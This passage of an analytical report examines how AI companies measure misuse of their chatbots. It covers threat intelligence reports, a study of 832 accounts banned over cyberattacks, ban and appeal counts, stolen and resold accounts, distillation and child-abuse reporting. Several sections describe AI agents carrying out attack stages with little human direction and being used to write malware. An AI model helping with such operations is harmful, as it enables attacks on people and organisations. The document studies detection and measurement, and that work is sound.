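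These numbers would double if the user base doubled, even if the chatbot and the share stayed the same. OpenAI similarly points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so some of it will appear in the conversations of any product with this many users. A large number of people in distress is a good reason to make sure that ChatGPT responds well to them, whatever caused the distress.

The Claude study includes a similar calculation for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Applying one product's rate to another is risky because the rate varies so much with the topic.

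Errors also grow with the user base. OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, "even small differences in how we measure" can significantly change the reported numbers. In a footnote, it compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it doesn't publish either rate.

False alarms can inflate a count of users much more than a count of messages. With the same average of 21 messages a week, suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user. If the software wrongly flags two in every 100,000 harmless messages, false alarms will be only a fifth of the flagged messages behind OpenAI's 0.01%. But they will be spread across many people, most of whom have just one, while the genuine signs are concentrated in a smaller group. About three fifths of the flagged users would then be false alarms, leaving about 220,000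 of the 560,000 people correctly flagged.

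## Threat intelligence reports as evidence of misuse

The published shares leave out espionage and organised crime almost entirely. Companies cover these in threat intelligence reports, which describe malicious operations they found and stopped. The reports describe each case in detail, but the cases are a small and unrepresentative selection of all misuse.

Three such reports came out in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission). In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series whose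 latest edition appeared in November, covers misuse of Gemini models and of other companies' AI tools.

### How a case gets into a report

A case starts with a signal that something is wrong, which Anthropic gets from detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public information. Misuse that resembles ordinary work may produce no signal, so a criminal who copies a security trainer's wording can go undetected. So can anyone whose method the detection tools don't yet look for.

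The AI use that a provider detects is sometimes only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a supposed think tank. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for the posts, and none of the articles came from OpenAI's models. If they had written the posts by hand, OpenAI might never have found the operation.

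The next stage is investigation, which is much easier when operators are careless. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese propaganda campaign whose operators had uploaded to ChatGPT a work report setting out their aims and how they planned to avoid detection. One criminal in Anthropic's September report had left server details and access tokens exposed. This stage is more likely to filter out careful operators, and it also filters out any case that investigators have no time to pursue.

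If the investigation finds a violation, the company bans the accounts. The reports leave out suspicious accounts that can't be shown to have broken a rule. A ban doesn't necessarily end the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after OpenAI had acted against it. The same people can therefore appear in two reports and look like two cases.

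Finally, the company chooses what to publish. Anthropic shares its findings "when relevant", and it picked the September cases because they were the most notable and novel. This leaves out routine misuse, even when the company has investigated it thoroughly. Anthropic gives 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud, but that doesn't mean influence operations are ten times as common.

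These stages can turn a rare kind of misuse into the most prominent one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Routine scams | State espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that use the AI | 10,000 | 20 |
| Produce a signal | 2,000 | 12 |
| Get a full investigation | 100 | 10 |
| End in a ban after investigation | 90 | 9 |
| Appear in the report | 2 | 6 |

Espionage makes up 0.2% of the operations but 75% of the published cases. Each decision that led to this gap was sensible, since an elaborate operation by a foreign state deserves more of an investigator's time than another scam.

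Google's cases are selected differently because many don't come from its own chatbot. In the May edition of its tracker, Google named three sources: activity on Gemini, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that organisations call in after a break-in. Mandiant can find attacks that used a rival's model or one that the attacker ran privately. But the victim has to notice the attack and hire Mandiant, and the investigators have to find traces of AI in what the attacker left behind. These cases also have no clear denominator. A break-in that involved another company's model can't be counted as a share of Gemini use, and nobody knows the total use of all AI tools.

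### What cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse exists, which defenders need to know even if it is rare. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and Mandiant found an attack framework that exploited known software flaws without human input. According to CyberInsider, the previous edition of Google's tracker described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

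Threat intelligence reports can show that a kind of misuse exists, but it is much harder to infer from them how common it is. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the case significant but "not a widespread operational reality", and judges autonomous attacks to be still largely aspirational. That judgement now looks dated, since Anthropic wrote by September 2026 that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Still, a handful of cases could be enough to include every class, so we can't infer from Anthropic's statement what fraction of attackers work this way.

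The number of cases in a report is also a minimum. OpenAI's October report describes two operations, but there may have been more. Counts within a case are minimums too. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published under the names of seven invented journalists, and there may be others it didn't find.

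Comparing successive reports does not show a trend in misuse. Anthropic's earlier reports appeared in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps between reports have been five, three and ten months. A report with twice as many cases might cover twice as much time or come from a larger team. Companies may also report cases long after they begin. The Iranian articles that OpenAI found started in July 2025, 15 months before the company described them.

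Counting cases also gives equal weight to cases that did very different amounts of harm. OpenAI rates propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. It put one campaign from its June report in the lowest category because the campaign was active on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. It put the fake think tank at the lower end of Category Three because that campaign was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

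Reports are more useful for showing how people misuse AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) explains that malicious groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models for different parts of the work. Many separate cases support this, and unpublished cases are unlikely to be completely different.

Even so, the impression these reports give depends on which cases a company picks. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. A month later, OpenAI found that the two campaigns it reported on closely resembled those of the pre-AI age and had "used AI to make some of the workflows easier" (quoted in Antoniuk). Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing hacking and OpenAI propaganda. Neither set of cases can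 show how much AI adds to misuse in general.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The most quantitative work of this kind, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over cyberattacks in the year to March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data from it.

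Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarized each account's activity, then extracted the techniques from the summaries. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned that year. The researchers included an account only if they had enough detail to match its activity to the catalogue. This probably favours accounts that did a lot before Anthropic banned them, since an account banned after one or two requests leaves little to match. The median account in the sample used Claude for 16 techniques, but the median for all accounts banned over cyberattacks may well be lower.

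| Purpose | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Hiding malicious code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, and few used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Such movement involved 6.5% of accounts but only 0.7% of observations, so its measured share again depends on the unit counted.

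About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. That doesn't show that programming tools attract attackers more than chatbots do, because writing malware involves programming and the selection rule may favour tools that leave a detailed record. To judge that, a reader would also need to know what share of harmless accounts use Claude Code.

### Why the risk score adds instead of multiplying

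Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The usual formula in computer security multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one is missing. The researchers add their three components instead, so that an account can still score highly when one is zero or unknown.

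They give two examples of accounts that a multiplied score would miss. One is a beginner who means no harm but produces a working attack tool while experimenting. The other is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victims. The table compares both accounts with a petty criminal's, using invented marks out of ten.

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
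|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with a dangerous tool | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Criminal with malware, no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Petty criminal with a few victims | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

Adding makes more sense than multiplying for a team deciding where to look first, because it puts the petty criminal last, while multiplying puts the petty criminal first and leaves out the other two.

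A high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or would have succeeded, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An account can score highly even if its user meant no harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above is therefore a share of worrying accounts, not of harmful attacks.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques used (0.27). Each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

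The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The researchers call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of the difference is probably due to their scoring, which gives extra weight to techniques of this kind.

### From 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that these attackers are moving toward riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

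Better detection could produce all of it. Suppose 10,000 accounts attempt cyberattacks in each half of the year, 8,000 of them low-risk and 2,000 at medium risk or above. Between the two halves, the company introduces a detector for activity inside victims' networks. It catches more of the riskier accounts but no more of the low-risk ones.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts | 8,000 | 8,000 |
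| Fraction caught | 5% | 5% |
| Low-risk accounts banned | 400 | 400 |
| Riskier accounts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraction caught | 10% | 25% |
| Riskier accounts banned | 200 | 500 |
| Riskier share of banned accounts | 33% | 56% |

The true share stays at 20%, and only the detector changes. But the share among banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%, and the number of bans rises from 600 to 900, so the problem also appears to be growing.

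Guru and colleagues offer some evidence that attackers' behaviour actually changed. In the second half, they saw 8.9% more cases of attackers listing the accounts on a system they had entered and 6.2% more automated data theft, while tool-building fell by 12%. We would expect these shifts if attackers were using Claude more inside networks. But the new detector in the example would shift the mix in the same direction, because it catches more of the accounts that work inside networks.

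These changes are also small compared with a 1.7-fold rise in the riskier share. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common ones hardly changed. A small overall change in scores can move many accounts from low to medium risk if they sit close to the line between the two. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share above the line from 33% to 56%.

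Better classifiers could also affect the scores, which are based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. Once a classifier can recognise a dangerous technique, an account that uses that technique can score higher than one that behaved the same way six months earlier.

A real increase is still plausible, because models improved a great deal over the year and attackers probably noticed. The true rise could be larger than the measured one if the most dangerous attackers also got better at hiding. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of accounts in each half of the year, and by recalculating the share using only detectors that ran all year and one fixed version of the score.

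The next comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the study's results to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk attackers. If the update works, the share of banned accounts that are riskier will probably rise again, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

### 67% of what?

Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 560 (67%) had used Claude to write malware. Some news reports said that 67% of banned accounts had used AI to prepare cyberattacks, but a high share is expected among accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the same figure and makes clear which accounts it covers.

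Applying the 67% figure to the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would wrongly imply that more than seven million of them were used to write malware. The table divides the same 560 accounts by four different totals, only the first of which is real.

| Divided by | Total | Share writing malware |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the study | 832 | 67% |
| All accounts banned over cyberattacks | 5,000 | At least 11% |
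| All banned accounts | 1,000,000 | At least 0.06% |
| All accounts | 100,000,000 | At least 0.0006% |

The last three shares are minimums because accounts outside the study may also have written malware. Without the real totals, the 67% only describes the behavior of attackers Anthropic has identified.

A similar confusion can arise from statements about attackers in general. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. The remark is a reasonable assumption, not a measurement. Even if it is right, we can't infer from it what share of AI use is harmful. If 100,000 attackers all used a chatbot with a billion users, they would make up 0.01% of its users.

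Growth figures have the same weakness. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS cautions that the figure needs context, since most of the attacks relied on existing methods. Part of the increase may also come from established attackers starting to use AI. A group that carries out 100 attacks a year and starts using a chatbot to translate its emails could add 100 attacks to the total without carrying out any more attacks than before.

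### Why companies publish

Critics say that companies publish these reports to promote themselves. The National (2026) quotes an X user who responded to Anthropic's September report by complaining that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, defends the reports but agrees that they are promotional: "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Businesses hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust, and a report about a foiled attack shows them that the company was watching for misuse.

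The commercial interest is sometimes easy to see. On the day Google released its November tracker, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post promoting a security product based on Gemini. OpenAI's June report concerns two Chinese campaigns. One criticised the building of data centres, on which OpenAI depends, and the other had links to a network of fake accounts that falsely accused OpenAI of leaking users' data. OpenAI found almost no public response to the posts, and it is unclear whether it would have published a separate report on an equally unsuccessful campaign against another industry.

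AI companies' self-interest probably affects which misuse cases they publish more than whether those cases are true. Marketing would favour cases in which the company's safeguards worked, but some published cases don't fit that pattern. Anthropic describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, and an attacker who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. OpenAI says its cases had little effect, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to say.

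Finding no cases of some kind of misuse among a selection of notable cases is much weaker evidence of its absence than finding none in a random sample. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and points to their extra safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to the newest models or have hidden their activity better.

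The main reply to the critics is that the reports support collective defence. Anthropic hopes that other AI developers will recognise the same patterns of misuse on their own services, and it passes information to authorities and other companies. Forrester compares this to the alerts that banks and other industries share about new attacks. I think the cases don't have to be representative to serve this aim, since a warning about a new method is useful to defenders even if only one group has used it.

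The other reply is Forrester's point that only the companies behind the models can see attackers using them, so without their reports the public would know much less about early attempts at autonomous attacks. Outsiders have trouble checking the reports for the same reason.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence in these reports. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, notes that Anthropic's September report includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other defenders can search for on their own systems. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described a theft method that one Russian group in the report had used. Propaganda leaves public posts that anyone can examine, and X appears to have suspended some of the accounts in OpenAI's June report independently of OpenAI.

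These checks can confirm that an operation took place, but the conversations with the AI and the list of cases the company left out remain private. A company could publish how many investigations it opened in each harm area, how many ended in a ban and how many it described publicly. These counts would reveal nothing more about any case, and readers could at least see how much selection took place after the first signal.

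## Counting banned, stolen and resold accounts

Anthropic publishes one broad enforcement count, the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The count includes routine abuse that never appears in a threat intelligence report, but also a lot of activity that harmed nobody. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in its August 2025 update, then rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 update and 11.4 million in the July 2026 update.

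| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Misuse of Claude may well have grown too, but the ban count is very weak evidence of how much.

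### Why a ban is not a harmful user

Anthropic bans some accounts for reasons unrelated to harm. Until August 2025, it listed only breaches of its usage policy as reasons for bans in its updates. Since January 2026, it has also listed breaches of its consumer and business terms and of its rules on supported regions. Either the count became broader or Anthropic began to describe it more fully. The total can now include both a fraudster and a student who writes an essay with Claude in an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason.

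One person can also account for many bans, because people who lose an account can open another. Faster enforcement can therefore raise the count even when misuse stays the same. Suppose 1,000 spammers send spam every day, each running one account at a time and replacing it as soon as they lose it. The company will ban 6,000 accounts in 180 days if it takes 30 days to catch each one, and 180,000 if it takes one day.

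Software can register accounts in bulk, which makes the effect much larger. If 1,000 operators had each registered 10,000 accounts in early 2026, and Anthropic had banned them all, those accounts would make up 10 million of the 11.4 million bans. The remaining 1.4 million would be slightly fewer than the total for the previous six months. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether something like this happened.

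New detection tools also raise the count. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from versions of Claude that each check for a specific kind of harm during conversations. The company can run several at once, so adding one can lead to bans for behaviour that previously went unnoticed.

Even a perfect count of harmful accounts would have to be divided by a total to give a share, and the ban figures don't include one. Dividing by active users would be misleading. If a service had 100 million active users, 11.4 million bans would look like 11% of them, even though any accounts the company banned at registration were never active users. The company would have to count bans only among accounts that had sent at least one message, and divide by all accounts that had sent one in the same period.

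### What 1,700 reversals can't tell

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 of its 1.45 million bans, which was 0.12% of bans and 3.3% of appeals. Neither percentage is the error rate. The first would be only if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won. The second covers only people who appealed, and they differ from people who didn't. A paying customer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal. A spammer with 10,000 accounts has little reason to, and neither does an honest person with a free account who can open a new one.

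If Anthropic reverses only mistaken bans, the calculation is:

mistaken bans = reversals / (fraction of wrongly banned people who appeal × fraction of those appeals that succeed)

The two fractions in the table are invented, but all four rows are compatible with the published figures.

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Mistaken bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
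| 90% | 90% | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 20% | 80% | 10,600 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 68,000 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 850,000 | 59% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the third is plausible. Only 3.6% of all bans led to an appeal, and wrongly banned people might not appeal much more often, particularly if most of them had free accounts.

Still, reversals rose 25-fold in 2026 while bans rose eightfold, and the success rate of appeals tripled to 10.6%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Some of the reversals may also apply to bans from an earlier period.

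Staff could measure the error rate much better by re-examining a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.2%. Reviewing 1,000 bans is also far less work than handling 398,000 appeals.

### Weighing customers by what they pay

A count of bans gives a free account that never sent a message the same weight as a company that spends millions of dollars. Anthropic also published a figure weighted by revenue in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 as a step towards selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of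 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts total revenue for the period at $33.2 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

This is thousands of times higher than the 0.002% of conversations that broke Anthropic's election rules, but it doesn't mean that 5% to 7% of Claude's use is harmful. The estimate includes breaches of commercial terms as well as the usage policy, and the filing doesn't identify the customers. It also seems to include everything these customers paid before Anthropic restricted them, not just what they paid for use that broke the rules. If a company spends $1 million on Claude and one of its teams spends $10,000 on something forbidden, the estimate may include the whole $1 million.

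The money probably came from relatively few accounts. If the 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of the year had paid all of it, they would have averaged roughly $150 to $200 each, though the payments and the bans cover slightly different periods. Accounts registered in bulk probably paid much less than that, or nothing, so heavy customers must have paid far more.

The estimate also depends on detection. Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September, so the estimate may omit violations from early in the year. Anthropic warns that the figure may change as it finds activity it had missed. Missing early violations would matter less than it seems, because 51% of the nine months' revenue came in the third quarter. Anthropic expects the share to shrink as it restricts more of these customers, though some may return through replacement accounts.

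### How a stolen account misleads every count

A compromised account is a legitimate customer's account or access key that someone else uses without permission. For example, the attacker in Anthropic's September report held a stolen key for about three weeks. The harmful requests, and usually the bill, appear under the victim's name.

Suppose a thief steals a dental practice's access key and uses it to write phishing emails to a bank's customers. If a classifier labels the thief's conversations correctly, the share of harmful conversations will be right. But a count of harmful accounts will include the practice and not the thief. If the AI company bans the account, the practice loses access, while the thief can switch to another stolen key. When the practice appeals and gets its account back, the reversal will make the ban look like a mistake, even though it stopped real phishing.

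Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can lead to bans on innocent customers and an overcount of harmful users. If 1,000 accounts show harmful use and thieves control 300 of them, banning all 1,000 will cut off 300 innocent customers. If five thieves control those 300 accounts and the other 700 each belong to a different person, only 705 people are responsible for the harmful use.

Theft also makes it harder to find abuse by looking at whole accounts. A thief who sends 1,000 requests through the account of a business that sends a million will barely change the account's averages. Clio would group the thief's conversations by topic regardless of who sent them, unless the stolen key belonged to one of the trusted organisations whose data Clio excludes.

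### Counting stolen access from outside

Researchers, security companies and courts can count stolen access without an AI company's usage data, but their counts are hard to compare because they use such different units.

| Source | What one unit is | What the count misses | What inflates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from password-stealing malware | A saved login for an AI service, taken from an infected computer | Logins stolen in other ways, and logs that criminals keep private | Repeated sales of the same log, and passwords that the owner has since changed |
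| Public code | A string of characters that looks like an access key | Keys in private code and messages | Copies of the same code, sample keys and cancelled keys |
| Decoy keys | A request from someone who took the bait | Thieves who avoid or never find the decoy | Automatic checks, and single thieves who send thousands of requests |
| Court filings | An account or payment that one side attributes to a defendant | Groups that nobody has sued or charged | Allegations that turn out to be wrong |
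| Criminal markets | An advertisement for an account or key | Private sales | Repeated advertisements, fake offers and accounts that the seller opened |

Finding a login in a malware log is good evidence that it was stolen, but not that anyone has used it. Finding an API key in public code isn't even evidence of theft, since the owner may have cancelled the key before anyone else noticed it.

Decoys are the most useful of these sources for studying harm because researchers can see what thieves do with access. But one busy thief can account for most of the requests, and thieves may behave differently with real accounts, where they have to avoid alerting the owner.

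Headlines about stolen AI accounts often give the number for sale, which can be thousands of times larger than the number used to do harm. An analyst has to estimate four fractions to get from the first number to the second. The table starts with 100,000 credentials for sale and uses guessed percentages to show how quickly the uncertainty grows.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for sale | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
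| Belong to different accounts | 30%: 30,000 | 60%: 60,000 | 90%: 90,000 |
| Still work | 5%: 1,500 | 20%: 12,000 | 50%: 45,000 |
| Someone buys and uses them | 5%: 75 | 25%: 3,000 | 60%: 27,000 |
| The use is harmful | 5%: 4 | 20%: 600 | 60%: 16,200 |

The estimate ranges from 4 to 16,200 abused accounts. This range is too wide, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the fractions are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% chance of falling between its low and high values, the 95% range is about 30 to 2,200 accounts. The top of that range is still about 77 times the bottom.

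An AI company could narrow the range by checking the credentials against its own records to see how many belong to different accounts and still work. Even if it knew the first two fractions exactly, the top of the range would be about 34 times the bottom, because most of the uncertainty is about what buyers do. Only the company could find that out, by examining how each account's use changed after the theft. It would also have to count the stolen accounts that were never offered for sale.

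### Resold access

Some people open accounts to resell access, so an account with an unknown user behind it isn't necessarily stolen. Several of the accounts that Clio found in 2024 were used this way. In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US security agencies describe a larger trade. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write that Chinese AI companies get around American companies' country restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations". The Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers, and send some requests through services that automatically obscure who is asking.

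Reselling can make a few harmful people look like many harmful accounts. Suppose a reseller serves 20,000 people through 200 accounts and sends each request through an account chosen at random. Twenty of those people are fraudsters who each make 50 harmful requests. These 1,000 requests average five per account, so about 199 of the 200 accounts will contain at least one. Over 99% of the accounts would then be counted as harmful, even though only 0.1% of the people using them made harmful requests.

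If the AI company bans all 200 accounts for reselling, it will cut off 20,000 people, nearly all of whom did nothing worse than buy resold access. The company's records wouldn't show that these people existed. Counting requests avoids some of this confusion, since a harmful request counts once whichever account it came through, but the company can't learn from that count how many people are behind the harmful requests.

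### Accounts that copy models

In illicit distillation, a few actors generate a lot of traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a news article on Anthropic's September report, gives 151 million exchanges for a single operation by Alibaba.

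Even if Anthropic had banned all 24,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, they would make up only 0.2% of its bans in that period. But distillation can make up most of the harmful use in a count of messages. If a service handles 10 billion exchanges in six months, and one million of them are scams, hacking and other misuse against people, the share of harmful use is 0.01%. One distillation campaign the size of Alibaba's would raise that share to about 1.5%, and more than 99% of the harmful exchanges would then be distillation. If the company stopped the campaign, its figure would fall by 99%, even with no change in the amount of misuse against people.

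Copying a model through distillation does not directly harm the public in the way that fraud does. Anthropic argues that it lets other developers acquire dangerous abilities without building equally strong safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but it is about what someone may later do with the copied model, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its products. Any count of misuse should therefore list distillation separately.

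Some campaigns involved members of the public without their knowledge. ClawBeat describes operators who silently passed their customers' requests to Claude and others who bought transcripts of people's conversations from resellers. This creates a privacy problem for those customers and also a measurement problem. The requests may be ordinary, such as help with a spreadsheet, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would label them harmless. The violation depends on who collects the answers and why. Conversely, if one of those customers asks for a phishing email, the request will appear to come from the laboratory's fraudulent account.

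There is no reliable total for distillation across the industry. The three US agencies accuse six companies of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from several American models in "millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. Anthropic accuses seven laboratories and counts only traffic to Claude. These disclosures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

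Anthropic's new defences may already have changed the trend. Early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that they have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is a wide range, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut. The number of fraudulent accounts might not fall with the amount of data harvested. Distillers might open more accounts to make up for the loss, and bans would then rise because the defences were working.

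### Reports of child abuse material

Anthropic also counts its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The reports concern misuse against other people, mostly involving images that users upload.

| Period | Reported to NCMEC | Unit | Detection method that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
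| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Matching against known material |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Matching against known material |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Matching and classifiers |

The number rose 36-fold, but the unit and the detection methods both changed. One report can cover several images, so the last figure might have been higher in the old unit. Matching calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, for each uploaded image and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. It can't recognise an image that isn't in the database. Classifiers can, but they raise more false alarms.

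New classifiers account for little of the 2026 total. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of the reports to matching and 2,018 to a classifier for new material. Another 193 concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to a child. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. Matching alone produced about 21 times as many reports as there were pieces of content a year earlier, when it was the only method Anthropic described.

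Growth in Claude's use could explain a large part of that. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, though revenue is a poor guide to how many people upload images, because much of it comes from businesses. The fingerprint database may also have grown, and Anthropic may have started checking more of its products. The earlier jump from 613 to 5,005 isn't broken down by method, so the classifiers could account for anything from a few reports to most of the increase.

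The count can't show how many offenders there are, because one person may upload hundreds of images or be the subject of several reports. It also leaves out images that people send to Claude through another company's cloud service, because Anthropic checks for known images only on its own products.

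## Harmful use that a company's own data cannot show

Most published statistics on harmful use have gaps like the one in Anthropic's count of child abuse images. Stolen accounts and minimum group sizes distort the data a company studies. Other harmful use never enters that data because the company excludes or deletes the records, or because the use happens on someone else's system.

### Records that companies exclude

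Tamkin and colleagues' published Clio results omit business plans and API customers. Anthropic's newer reports on how people use Claude at work are broader, and the June 2026 edition also covers the API that Anthropic runs itself (Anthropic, 2026).

The API gap could matter a lot for measuring misuse, because attackers often need help with programming. Mishcon de Reya notes that writing malware was the most common use of Claude among the 832 accounts banned over cyberattacks. A sample of ordinary chats would miss any of this work done through the API. If chats make up 60% of all use, and 0.05% of chats and 0.3% of other use are harmful, then the harmful share of all use is 0.15%, three times the share for chats.

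OpenAI excludes more from its *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics on how individuals use ChatGPT. The statistics omit enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool. According to an early-2026 description of the method, OpenAI also removed deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training or gave their age as under 18.

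A careful fraudster is probably more likely than other people to delete conversations and opt out of training. Removing banned accounts lowers measured misuse more directly, because it excludes people OpenAI has already caught. These exclusions matter little for the purpose of Signals, which is to show what topics people use ChatGPT for, but anyone who used the sample to measure misuse would underestimate it.

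They might also find a false trend. The early-2026 sample ran from July 2024 to December 2025, so OpenAI had much longer to catch abusers from the first month than from the last. Suppose that 0.1% of messages are harmful in every month, and that OpenAI bans the accounts behind half of them within a month and 90% within 18 months. If it removes banned accounts when it publishes the data, the harmful share will appear to rise fivefold, from about 0.01% in July 2024 to 0.05% in December 2025.

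In *Download data and methodology*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) let anyone reuse the Signals statistics. Several of them also wrote OpenAI's earlier paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, which probably excluded banned accounts too. The earlier paper sampled conversations and took one message from each, while Signals samples messages directly and so gives long conversations more weight.

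### Records that companies don't keep

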